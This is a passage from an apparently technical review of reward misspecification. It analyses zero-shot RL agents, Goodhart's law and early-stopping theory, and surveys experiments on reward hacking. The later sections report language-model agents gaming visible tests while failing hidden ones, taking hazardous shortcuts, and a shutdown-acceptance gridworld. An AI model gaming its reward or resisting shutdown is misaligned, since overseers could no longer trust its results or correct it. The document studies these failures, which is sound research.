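| Inferred, 5 features | **1.38** | 0.55 | −0.38 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Inferred, 7 features | 0.63 | 1.08 | −0.38 | −0.33 | **1.63** |

With five features, the protection remains. The second harmonic completes two cycles around the ring, so it has the same value at opposite states and adds 0.75 to both $s=0$ and $s=4$. With seven, the exploit returns, because the third harmonic lowers $s=0$ by 0.75 and raises $s=4$ by the same amount. The protection therefore disappears in one step rather than fading steadily as the model improves.

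The projection condition holds in all three models. Inference keeps all of the true reward, because the features capture it exactly, and discards some of the bonus in every model. With three features, the mean squared error falls from 1.125 in the supplied reward to 0.42 in the inferred reward. With seven features, the error falls to 0.98, but the agent still goes to the worst state.

### A real hazard at one state

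Now suppose the supplied reward is correct and includes a penalty of 3 at $s=0$, perhaps for a hole in the floor. The true reward there is $1-3=-2$. The exact optimiser stops one step short, at $s=1$ or $s=7$, and earns 0.71. With three features the inferred reward is

$$\hat r = \cos\theta - 0.375 - 0.75\cos\theta = -0.375 + 0.25\cos\theta.$$

The agent walks into the hole and earns $-2$ per step. The projection condition fails here, as it should. The supplied reward contains no mistake, so inference can only discard part of the true reward.

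This inferred reward is the same as the one for the mistaken bonus, except for the constant, so the agent follows the same policy in both cases. Whether that policy protects anyone depends on what the designer meant. The table compares the true rewards when each change to the cosine is a mistake and when it is intended.

| Change to the cosine | Zero-shot agent | Exact optimiser | Advantage of zero-shot agent |
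|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus at $s=4$, mistaken | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Bonus at $s=4$, intended | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Penalty at $s=0$, mistaken | 1 | 0.71 | +0.29 |
| Penalty at $s=0$, intended | −2 | 0.71 | −2.71 |

Ignoring such bonuses helps on average if more than a third of them are mistakes, but ignoring the penalties helps only if more than 90% of them are. The exact optimiser loses little by avoiding a state with a mistaken penalty, because a neighbouring state is nearly as good, whereas the zero-shot agent loses a lot by ignoring a real penalty.

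The harm also covers a wider range of sizes than the protection did. The exact optimiser leaves $s=0$ once the penalty exceeds 0.29, but the zero-shot agent stays there until the penalty reaches 4. Above 4, the inferred reward is inverted, so the agent goes to $s=4$, where it earns $-1$. The agent therefore does worse than the exact optimiser for any penalty above 0.29 except exactly 4, where the inferred reward is flat and the agent could go anywhere.

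With five features, a penalty of 3 gives an inferred reward of $-0.88$ at $s=0$, $-0.20$ at $s=1$ and $0.38$ at $s=2$. The agent therefore avoids the hazard but stays two steps away, where it earns 0. It does the same with seven features, and goes to $s=1$ or $s=7$ only with all eight. Five features are the best compromise in this example because they still block the mistaken bonus and no longer send the agent into the hazard.

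### A mistake that covers many states

If the designer gets the sign wrong and supplies $-\cos\theta$, inference does not protect against the mistake. The features express this reward exactly, so the inferred reward equals the supplied one. Both agents go to $s=4$ and earn $-1$, however many harmonics we add. Inference discards no part of the mistake or the true reward, so both sides of the projection condition are zero and inference has no advantage.

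Most real mistakes probably fall between a single spike and a complete reversal. Suppose a bug adds 2 at each of three neighbouring states, $s=3$, $4$ and $5$. The exact optimiser chooses $s=3$ or $s=5$, which have the highest supplied reward, and earns a true reward of $-0.71$. The three bonuses reinforce one another in the regression, so the inferred reward becomes $0.75 - 0.21\cos\theta$, which peaks at $s=4$. The zero-shot agent goes there and earns $-1$, which is worse than the exact optimiser.

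This happens even though the projection condition holds and inference lowers the mean squared error slightly, from 1.5 to 1.29. The exact optimiser benefits from details that are still correct in the supplied reward, namely that the reward is higher at $s=3$ than at $s=4$, whereas blurring loses those details and keeps the mistake.

### A state with no reward labels

So far the regression has used labels from every state equally. Suppose instead that nobody labelled the state where the reward was changed. The other seven labels follow $\cos\theta$ exactly, so least squares infers $\cos\theta$ everywhere, and the agent goes to $s=0$. If the unlabelled state is $s=4$, the agent ignores any mistaken bonus there, however large, and earns 1 per step. If it is $s=0$, the agent also ignores any real hazard there, and a penalty of 100 leaves it earning $-99$ per step.

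The results are the same with five or seven features. With eight, the seven labels no longer determine the fit. The projection condition can't distinguish the bonus from the hazard, because the supplied reward, the true reward and the fit are identical over the labelled states. An exact optimiser would differ only if it received the reward at the missing state.

Between no labels and an equal share, the effect changes smoothly. Let the altered state make up a fraction $p$ of the labels, with the rest spread evenly over the other seven. With three features, working through the weighted regression shows that the agent changes its destination when the bonus or penalty exceeds

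$$\frac{5+16p}{14p}.$$

If each state makes up an equal share of the labels, $p = 1/8$, the threshold is 4, as before. If the altered state makes up only 1% of the labels, the threshold rises to about 37. The agent then resists much larger mistaken bonuses, but it also walks into states with much larger penalties. This is an extreme form of the problem with rare states that Tu and colleagues describe.

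Too many labels at the altered state have the opposite effect. If that state makes up half the sample, the threshold falls to 1.86, below the 2 at which the exact optimiser switches. A bonus of 1.9 at $s=4$ then makes the zero-shot agent switch but not the exact optimiser. This could happen if someone collected labels by running a policy that spends most of its time in one state.

These results assume that the agent uses regression. The forward-backward formula $z_r = \mathbb{E}[rB]$ instead treats a missing state as if its reward were zero, as Touati and Ollivier explain. Adding 10 to every reward should not affect the agent's behaviour, but with this formula it can when a state is missing. If $s=0$ has no label, the formula counts its reward as 0, while its neighbours now have rewards near 10.7. With three features, the resulting dip inverts the inferred reward, and the agent goes to $s=4$.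 When labels come from a different distribution than the training data, Touati and Ollivier correct for this by first fitting the reward to $B$ with linear regression. Here that restores the regression result, including its failure to detect the hazard.

### The choice of features and the size of the ring

The calculation favours the zero-shot agent by giving it features that match the true reward. An agent that uses Laplacian eigenfunctions would have similar features, because the sine and cosine are the main eigenfunctions on a grid, as Touati and colleagues note. But forward-backward agents learn their features, and Touati and Ollivier say they have no rigorous proof that training captures smooth patterns first.

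Suppose the three features were the constant and the third harmonic. They can express none of the true reward but part of a bonus at $s=4$, so the inferred reward is $h/8 - (h/4)\cos 3\theta$. This peaks at $s=4$ for any positive $h$, so even a mistaken bonus of 0.1, which the exact optimiser would ignore, sends the zero-shot agent to the worst state. With a bonus of 3, the agent still earns $-1$ even though the projection condition is satisfied, since the part that inference discards has squared size 0.70 for the mistake and only 0.50 for the true reward.

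A larger ring increases both the protection and the harm. On a ring with an even number $n$ of states, a mistaken bonus opposite the goal does not mislead an agent using the three smooth features until its height reaches $n/2$. With 100 states, the agent is therefore protected from bonuses between 2 and 50. Using 21 features lowers the upper limit to about 10, so a better model removes most of the protection. But with three features the agent also enters a hazard at $s=0$ with a penalty of up to 50, even though the neighbouring state has a true reward of 0.998.

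### What so small a model leaves out

The agent can reach every state on the ring and stay there without any skill, so the calculation leaves out exploits that need precise control. The ring is also deterministic, as were all the environments in which Touati and colleagues tested their agents, so a wrong reward can't lead the agent to take a risk that only sometimes ends badly.

The results also change if the agents discount later rewards, because the length of the journey then matters. Suppose the exact optimiser starts at $s=0$ and the mistaken bonus of 3 is at $s=4$. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the bonus is too far away to justify moving, so the optimiser stays at $s=0$ and earns a true 1. Discounting protects it even though its inference has no error. But discounting harms the five-feature agent if it starts at $s=4$. Its inferred reward has a second peak there, and with $\gamma = 0.8$ it doesn't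 cross the low-reward states to reach the higher peak at $s=0$. It stays on the mistaken bonus, whereas the three-feature agent moves away because its inferred reward has only one peak.

Assuming perfect pretraining is also generous. With a bonus of 3 and three features, the inferred rewards at $s=0$ and $s=4$ differ by only 0.5, compared with 2 without the bonus. Errors in the learned networks equivalent to adding 0.3 to the reward at $s=4$ and subtracting 0.3 at $s=0$ would send the agent to the wrong side. A different inference rule, such as the BLS method from Tu and colleagues, could also change the agent's destination, even with the same features.

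Both agents on the ring reach the peak of whatever reward they optimise. An agent that headed from $s=0$ towards the mistaken bonus but stopped halfway, at $s=2$, would earn a true reward of 0 instead of $-1$.

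## Theory and simulation on stopping short of the optimum

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, explains geometrically when stopping optimization early raises the true return and derives a rule for when to stop. If a zero-shot agent fell short of the optimum in the same way, these results would support the claim that imperfect policy inference protects against misspecified rewards.

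### Policies as points in a polytope

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The occupancy measure resembles the successor measure, but it covers a whole run from the environment's usual starting states and also includes actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, it is a list of 40 numbers, so each policy is a point in a 40-dimensional space.

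Together these points form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. The corners are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and the rest of the solid consists of policies that act partly at random. The expected return of a policy is $V_r^\pi = \eta^\pi \cdot r$, the sum of the rewards weighted by occupancy. A reward is therefore a direction in this space, and an optimal policy is a point of the polytope that lies furthest in that direction. At least one such point is a corner.

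Some differences between rewards don't affect which policy is better. Karwowski and colleagues remove them by projecting each reward onto the dimensions that the polytope occupies. The projected angle between two rewards is the angle between these projections. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose an optimiser starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the supplied return fastest (steepest ascent). At first it moves straight along the supplied reward, so the true return also rises if the projected angle between the supplied and true rewards is below 90°. Eventually the optimiser meets a face of the polytope, where the policy has stopped using some action in some state, and it has to move along that face. If the new direction makes an angle of more than 90° with the true reward, the true return falls while the supplied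 return continues to rise, which is the Goodhart effect.

The path turns again each time it meets a new face. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the supplied return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the path bends further and further away from the supplied reward. True return therefore becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues. A fall is less likely when the angle between the supplied and true rewards is small, because the path has to bend further before following it lowers true return.

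### How often the true return falls

The same paper tests this account in four families of small simulated environments:

- Gridworlds, where the agent moves between cells.
- Cliff worlds, which are gridworlds with a drop along one edge that the agent may slip into.
- Environments with random transitions.
- Trees, where each action leads down a different branch.

For each environment, the researchers drew a true reward and a second reward at random. They blended the two in different proportions to get ten supplied rewards, ranging from accurate to unrelated to the true reward. They optimised each one with value iteration, a standard algorithm for small, fully known environments, so they used no neural networks or learned features.

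They varied how hard the agent optimised, which they call optimisation pressure, in two ways. One method adds a bonus for acting randomly, and the other has the agent choose actions with probabilities that rise with their Q-values. Under both methods, the agent acts at random at the lowest pressure and follows an optimal policy at the highest.

To measure the Goodhart effect, the paper rescales returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is then

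$$\max_\lambda V_{r^*}^{\pi_\lambda} - V_{r^*}^{\pi_1},$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\pi_\lambda$ is the policy that optimises the supplied reward at pressure $\lambda$, with $\lambda = 1$ for full optimisation. The drop height is zero if full optimisation gives the highest true return.

The simulation produced 30,400 data points, and the true return dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, an agent would have gained nothing by stopping early. The drops also tended to be small, averaging less than 3% of the range between the worst and best policies in a follow-up on random environments. Drops grew with the angle between the rewards and were slightly smaller when the agent discounted the future more heavily. The number of states had no clear effect.

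The 19.3% figure depends on the researchers' choice of environments and rewards. Blending two random rewards also spreads the mistake over many states, whereas a designer's mistake may affect only one odd posture or leave out one consideration. The experiment shows that the Goodhart effect is common even without contrived examples, but it doesn't measure how often real design mistakes cause it.

### A rule for when to stop

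Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its projected angle from the supplied reward is at most $\theta$. An optimiser is about to move from policy $A$ to policy $B$. Theorem 1 of the paper determines whether this could lower the true return. Some true reward within $\theta$ of the supplied reward $r$ makes $B$ worse than $A$ if and only if

$$\frac{V_r^{\pi_B} - V_r^{\pi_A}}{\|\eta^{\pi_B} - \eta^{\pi_A}\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|\bar r\|,$$

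where $\bar r$ is the projected supplied reward. The left-hand side is the supplied return gained per unit of distance.

The left-hand side equals $\|\bar r\|$ times the cosine of the angle between the move and the supplied reward. The angle between the move and the true reward can be up to $\theta$ larger, and the true return falls only if that larger angle exceeds 90°. The move is therefore safe as long as its angle to the supplied reward is at most $90° - \theta$, which means the cosine is at least $\sin\theta$.

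It follows (Corollary 1) that the optimiser should stop at the first policy whose next step satisfies the inequality. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, apparently by mistake.) Because the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, every later step would also be unsafe for some possible true reward. The policy where the optimiser stops has the highest worst-case true return of any on the path. The optimiser stops at the first turn if $\theta$ is close to 90° and can continue almost to the end if $\theta$ is small.

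In the simulations, the rule removed every drop but also lost a lot of true reward. The table shows the losses, as a range where the two ways of varying optimisation pressure gave different figures.

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Gridworlds | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Gridworlds with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
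| Cliff worlds | 44% | 42–44% |

The losses arise because the rule guards against a fall in any possible true reward within the angle. According to Karwowski and colleagues, if the optimiser continued just past the stopping point, almost surely only one of these rewards would fall, while most of the others would rise. Some single runs lost all their reward by stopping, and one gained 62%.

The paper also plots these losses against the size of the drop, for the runs that had one. The fitted line starts at a loss of about 39% for the smallest drops and reaches zero at a drop of 0.21. On average, then, stopping early helped only if full optimisation would have lost more than a fifth of the available range. The line explains only 23% of the variation, but the pattern gives little reason to expect protection from a shortfall of arbitrary size, since even a rule designed to prevent the Goodhart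 effect usually loses more than it saves.

Karwowski and colleagues sketch a way to recover some of that loss. When the optimiser reaches the stopping point, it gets a better estimate of the true reward, which reduces $\theta$ and lets it continue. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the estimates become arbitrarily accurate.

### Another corner of the polytope

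None of this work mentions zero-shot agents, so the comparison that follows is our own inference from the two theories.

An agent trained with early stopping ends partway along a path to the best policy for the supplied reward. A zero-shot agent with perfect pretraining follows the best policy for the inferred reward instead, so it is not on that path. In the polytope, projection error changes the direction of the reward, and the agent goes as far as it can in the new direction.

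Optimizing the inferred reward instead of the supplied one normally takes the agent to a different corner of the polytope. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies a similar polytope defined over states alone, and notes that every reward has an optimal policy at a corner and every corner is optimal for some reward. Usually a corner is optimal for a range of reward directions. If the supplied and inferred rewards fall within the same range, the zero-shot agent behaves exactly like a fully trained one, and projection error neither protects against a misspecified reward nor does harm. Once the inferred reward leaves that range, the agent jumps to another corner. This explains the sudden switches on the ring, where a slightly larger bonus sent the agent to the opposite side.

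Least squares shrinks a reward. On the ring, for example, the inferred reward for a bonus of 3 varied much less than the supplied reward. This shrinkage doesn't by itself weaken optimisation, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal. Tu and colleagues even rescale the task vector to length 1 at each step of their method. The size of the inferred reward would matter only if the agent balanced it against something of fixed size, such as a bonus for acting randomly.

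The ring shows how different the two kinds of shortfall are. For simplicity, we track only the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state, and the early stopper starts with equal shares. With the true reward $\cos\theta$ and a mistaken bonus of 3 at $s=4$, the supplied and true rewards are 78° apart. (Here $\theta$ is the position on the ring, as before, not the bound on the angle.) Steepest ascent first moves time away from $s=3$ and $s=5$, which have the lowest supplied reward, and the true reward rises from 0 to 0.12. Once the agent spends no time in those two states, the path changes direction and the true reward falls to $-1$ at $s=4$.

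A designer who correctly bounds the angle at 78° would stop the agent at this first turn. The table compares the true reward per step in this case and two others, all with the same bound.

| Supplied reward | Early stopper | Zero-shot agent, three features | Exact optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken bonus of 3 at $s=4$ | 0.12 | 1 | −1 |
| Intended penalty of 3 at $s=0$ | 0.08 | −2 | 0.71 |
| Sign of the whole reward reversed | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

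In each case the early stopper still divides its time among several states, so it earns a middling reward. The zero-shot agent commits fully to one state, which gives it the best possible result with the mistaken bonus and the worst possible with the real hazard.

With the reversed reward, the angle is 180°, so the designer's bound is wrong and the rule's guarantee doesn't apply. Stopping early still halves the harm, because the agent moves only part of the way in the wrong direction. Projection error, as before, has no effect on this mistake. Partial optimisation somewhat limits the damage from any mistake, whereas projection error can only change the outcome of mistakes that the features distort.

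### Which errors resemble stopping early

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the errors of zero-shot methods into inference, reward and approximation errors. Approximation errors, which arise when the networks fail to learn the successor measure or the policies accurately, most resemble stopping optimisation early. If pretraining ends before the policy for some task vector has finished improving, that policy may lie partway between random behaviour and the best policy for the inferred reward. If the inferred reward is also close to the supplied one, the agent behaves much like one that stopped optimising the supplied reward early.

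But a badly trained network may not produce a policy on that path. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value is deterministic, so it is at a corner of the state-action polytope however wrong its estimates are. That corner may score badly under both the supplied and the true reward. The same performance gap could come from an agent that has partly learned to earn the supplied reward or from one that often falls over, and the protection claim depends on the agent being the first kind.

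Noise in the reward labels resembles partial optimisation only on average. If half of the samples on the ring lead the agent to $s=0$ and half lead it to $s=4$, its average true reward is 0, the same as if it divided its time equally between the two states. But in any single run, it goes all the way to one state or the other.

Other methods keep the supplied reward intact but limit which behaviours the agent can choose. *Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) objects that forward-backward methods can lose task-relevant information when they project the reward. It instead learns basis functions for policies' occupancies. Any policy's occupancy is a fixed term plus a weighted sum of these functions, so at test time the agent searches for the weights that maximise the return under the supplied reward.

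With enough basis functions, this search covers the whole polytope and finds the same corner as an exact optimiser, including any exploit that the supplied reward favours. With too few, it covers only a slice, and the agent is protected only if that slice leaves out the exploit. This also differs from stopping early, because the agent still fully optimises the supplied reward within the slice.

The closest match is an agent deliberately trained to stay near a reference policy, like those in Ollivier's analysis of the best successor features. The penalty for leaving that policy keeps the agent from reaching a corner. Quantilisers, which choose at random from the best fraction of options, and other deliberately limited optimisers serve the same purpose. Someone has to build in these limits and choose their strength, so they are not side effects of imperfect policy inference.

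### How much error is the right amount

The stopping rule gives up more supplied reward when $\theta$, the bound on how wrong that reward might be, is larger. The designer estimates $\theta$, perhaps from expert judgements of a few policies. If the estimate is too low, the true reward may in the worst case fall as much as it would without the rule. On the ring with the mistaken bonus, for example, any bound from 44° to 90° stops the agent at the first turn, but a bound of 40° lets it continue past the point where the true reward begins to fall.

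For a given supplied reward, a zero-shot agent makes the same projection error whether that reward is right or badly wrong. With early stopping, a designer who comes to doubt the reward more can stop optimising sooner, but the projection error of a pretrained model stays fixed.

If we don't know the direction of the reward misspecification, inference error can only weaken a worst-case guarantee. Let $\theta$ bound the angle between the true and supplied rewards, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the supplied and inferred rewards. Then we know only that the true reward lies within $\theta + \varphi$ of the inferred one. The two errors might add up, or they might cancel, as they do on the ring with the mistaken bonus, where the inferred reward points in exactly the same direction as the true one.

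Early stopping can't detect a misspecified reward either. It limits how much reward a policy can gain but, as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, doesn't distinguish earned reward from hacked reward. Its advantage is that the designer can choose how much reward to give up.

### Later work and objections

The angle in these results gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that no sensible policy would visit. John Wentworth raised a related objection in the comments on a blog post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that in the usual examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy is a good approximation within a familiar range of behaviour and breaks down completely outside it. If a reward is approximately right everywhere, he argued, optimising it is approximately safe. One of the paper's authors agreed that two rewards can seem close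 on familiar behaviour but be far apart in angle. A designer who judged $\theta$ from familiar behaviour could therefore set it much too low.

Another commenter suspected that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game that rewards moving right, the first improvements over random play also make Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a cautious rule might stop training before he learns to jump. A reply pointed out that a bound on the angle can rule out perverse true rewards, such as a reward for falling into pits. A third commenter doubted that training a large language model with reinforcement learning resembles steepest ascent in the polytope.

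Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with the correlation between the supplied reward and the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. They call the supplied reward a proxy if the two correlate, and define reward hacking as optimising the proxy but getting less true return than the base policy. In one of their examples, the base policy imitates human drivers, and the proxy is average traffic speed, which usually goes with short journeys. An agent that maximises average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while other cars wait indefinitely.

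Let $c$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy $\pi_0$. Write $\Delta^*$ and $\Delta$ for the improvements of a new policy over $\pi_0$ in true and supplied return, each averaged over discounted time and divided by the standard deviation of that reward under $\pi_0$. As long as the new policy visits nothing that the base policy never visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

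$$\Delta^* \ge \frac{1}{c}\Big(\Delta - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The term $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It grows quickly when the new policy spends much more time somewhere than the base policy did. The designer can therefore protect against reward hacking by penalising this divergence, with a stronger penalty when the correlation is weaker. In all five test environments, optimising the proxy gave less true reward than the base policy when there was no penalty, and more when the best penalty on occupancies was used.

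We can apply this bound to the ring, with a base policy that spends equal time in every state. The exact optimiser and the zero-shot agent each end up in a single state, so $\chi^2$ is 7 for both, and inference error doesn't keep the zero-shot agent any closer to the base policy. With the mistaken bonus, the bound guarantees less true reward for the zero-shot agent than for the exact optimiser, because the zero-shot agent earns less supplied reward at the same distance from the base policy. The zero-shot agent actually earns more true reward because its features match the true reward, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

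Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that algorithms for learning from logged data might also prevent reward hacking, because these algorithms often keep the agent close to that data, but leave this to future work. Many zero-shot agents also learn from logged data. If staying close to the data protects them, more accurate policy inference would not necessarily remove that protection.

Other work examines how often the proxy has large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If they follow a power law, under which extreme errors are much more common, and the true goal has fewer extreme values, then the options that score highest on the proxy tend to be worse on the goal. Deliberate limits on optimisation can fail in this setting. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*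 (2025) summarises an earlier result that when rewards have such heavy tails, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low true reward and only a small penalty for departing from the original policy. That penalty is KL divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ.

Projection shrinks isolated spikes in the reward error the most, so a mistake must be larger before it misleads the agent. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, extreme ones remain just as disproportionately common in the inferred reward. A power law keeps its exponent when every error is made a hundred times smaller, and a weighted sum of such errors has the same exponent.

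## Experiments that vary the optimiser or corrupt the reward

In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, agents sometimes earned more true reward when they optimised a flawed reward less strongly. Other experiments test the same idea on agents with neural networks. Some change how capable the agent is and keep its flawed reward fixed, while others keep the algorithm and replace the reward with one that is plainly wrong. All these agents are conventional, without successor features or forward-backward maps, so any conclusions about zero-shot agents are inferences.

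### Larger networks and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control simulated traffic, set pandemic restrictions, dose insulin and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these environments, trained each agent on one of them and scored it on the true reward. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in their networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the true reward.

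| Environment | Flaw in the supplied reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Abrupt fall |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No fall |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
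| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Gradual fall |

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt falls phase transitions, because the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively at some network size. In one traffic task, the agent drives a car merging onto a motorway, and the supplied reward is the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stop on the ramp, which raises both the average speed and the average commute time, much as in Laidlaw and colleagues' example.

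A similar switch occurred on the ring, where adding two features led the agent to the worst state. Those features changed the inferred reward, whereas here the reward stays the same and a larger network learns a better policy for it.

Sudden changes are hard to predict from a trend, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They used small or medium networks as trusted policies because these earned a reasonable true reward without exploiting the flaw. In the merging task, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. Every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task.

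Three other measures of capability gave similar results. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with that reward. In traffic, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the supplied reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic task, more testing for infections gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly and the supplied reward again stayed about the same.

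In the last two results, the true reward fell while the supplied reward changed little, which complicates the removal claim. Two zero-shot agents with the same performance gap could therefore differ in how much they exploit a mistake in the supplied reward.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the misspecified rewards they supplied and the true rewards over 30 runs of each policy. It was positive in every environment they tested except the merging task with average speed, but agents still exploited several of the positively correlated rewards. The correlation was higher early in training than for the final policies, which fits Wentworth's objection that a proxy can work for familiar behaviour and fail elsewhere.

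Some of these falls depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged the results as a patient who wants the cheapest treatment would, but many patients would prefer the larger network's plan. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so its main failing was the political damage from acting before the public saw a crisis.

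Agents can also learn a useful skill from a flawed reward. As their networks grew, Riverraid agents penalised for shooting flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game.

These experiments support the idea behind the protection claim, that a weaker optimiser can do better with a wrong reward. They don't measure how much worse a weaker optimiser does when the reward is right, because every agent was trained on a flawed reward.

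### Larger language models and learned rewards

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a language model is optimised too far for a reward model's score. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. The large model's score is the true reward here, and a small model's score is the supplied reward.

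Gao and colleagues optimised the supplied reward in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method moved the model from its original behaviour by the KL divergence, and let $d$ be its square root. The true reward then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

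where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the result for 60,000. The curves also show that an agent benefits from incomplete optimisation only if full optimisation would have taken it well past the peak in true reward. Before the peak, any shortfall lowers true reward.

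A better reward model allows more optimisation. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward fell more slowly. More training data also raised the true reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this work the closest experiment to its own, but notes that the earlier work gives no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

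A more capable language model, however, did not exploit the reward more. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between supplied and true reward was almost the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it could have missed a trend.

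These results may differ from Pan and colleagues' because increasing a model's size has different effects in the two settings. A larger traffic controller can learn a manoeuvre that a small one can't, whereas Gao and colleagues suggested that a larger language model may only be better at imitating the human answers it first learned from. They also doubted that their models were capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that are.

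Distance from the starting policy was a poor measure of exploitation. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy add distance without raising either reward. Errors in a zero-shot agent's networks could cause such changes.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty worked like early stopping, because the true reward still depended only on how far the model had moved. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

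### Later evidence on capability

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Zero-shot agents with few features can have a similar weakness.

Some recent experiments support Pan and colleagues' finding that exploitation can appear suddenly. In a coding environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that also showed some understanding of how the flawed evaluator worked when probed directly.

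Other experiments suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checks their programs with hidden tests. Strong and weak models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did substantially worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability rose but never reached zero. Being weaker did not protect these models, because they could still satisfy the supplied reward and did so with more brittle programs.

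*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that scaling reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. The lowest rate was 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with a better-designed reward and clean data.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. It cites, as suggestive evidence, a more controlled comparison within one model family on a tool-use benchmark. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning.

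These results conflict less than they seem to, because more reinforcement learning and more general ability have different effects. Reinforcement learning makes a model pursue its reward harder. General ability can also help a model identify the task's purpose. For example, a coding agent can read the specification and write a program that does more than pass the visible tests. Better policy inference makes a zero-shot agent follow its reward labels more closely but gives it no more information about what the designer intended, so the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero is probably the closer analogy.

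*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models on text versions of small gridworlds that have a visible reward and a hidden one for the intended behaviour. It calls its first tests zero-shot because the models had no training on the task, but the models did not use the zero-shot methods discussed here. In one gridworld, the model can take a shortcut through a hazard, and the hidden reward penalises this even when no supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini earned 28.09 in visible reward but only 13.39 in hidden reward.

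In another gridworld, which tests whether the model accepts being shut down, an error seems to have given protection by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden reward of 41.27, close to the maximum, with a visible reward of −1.64. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, so it walked onto the tile and never resisted the shutdown. The error helped only because this particular misreading led to the behaviour the designers wanted.

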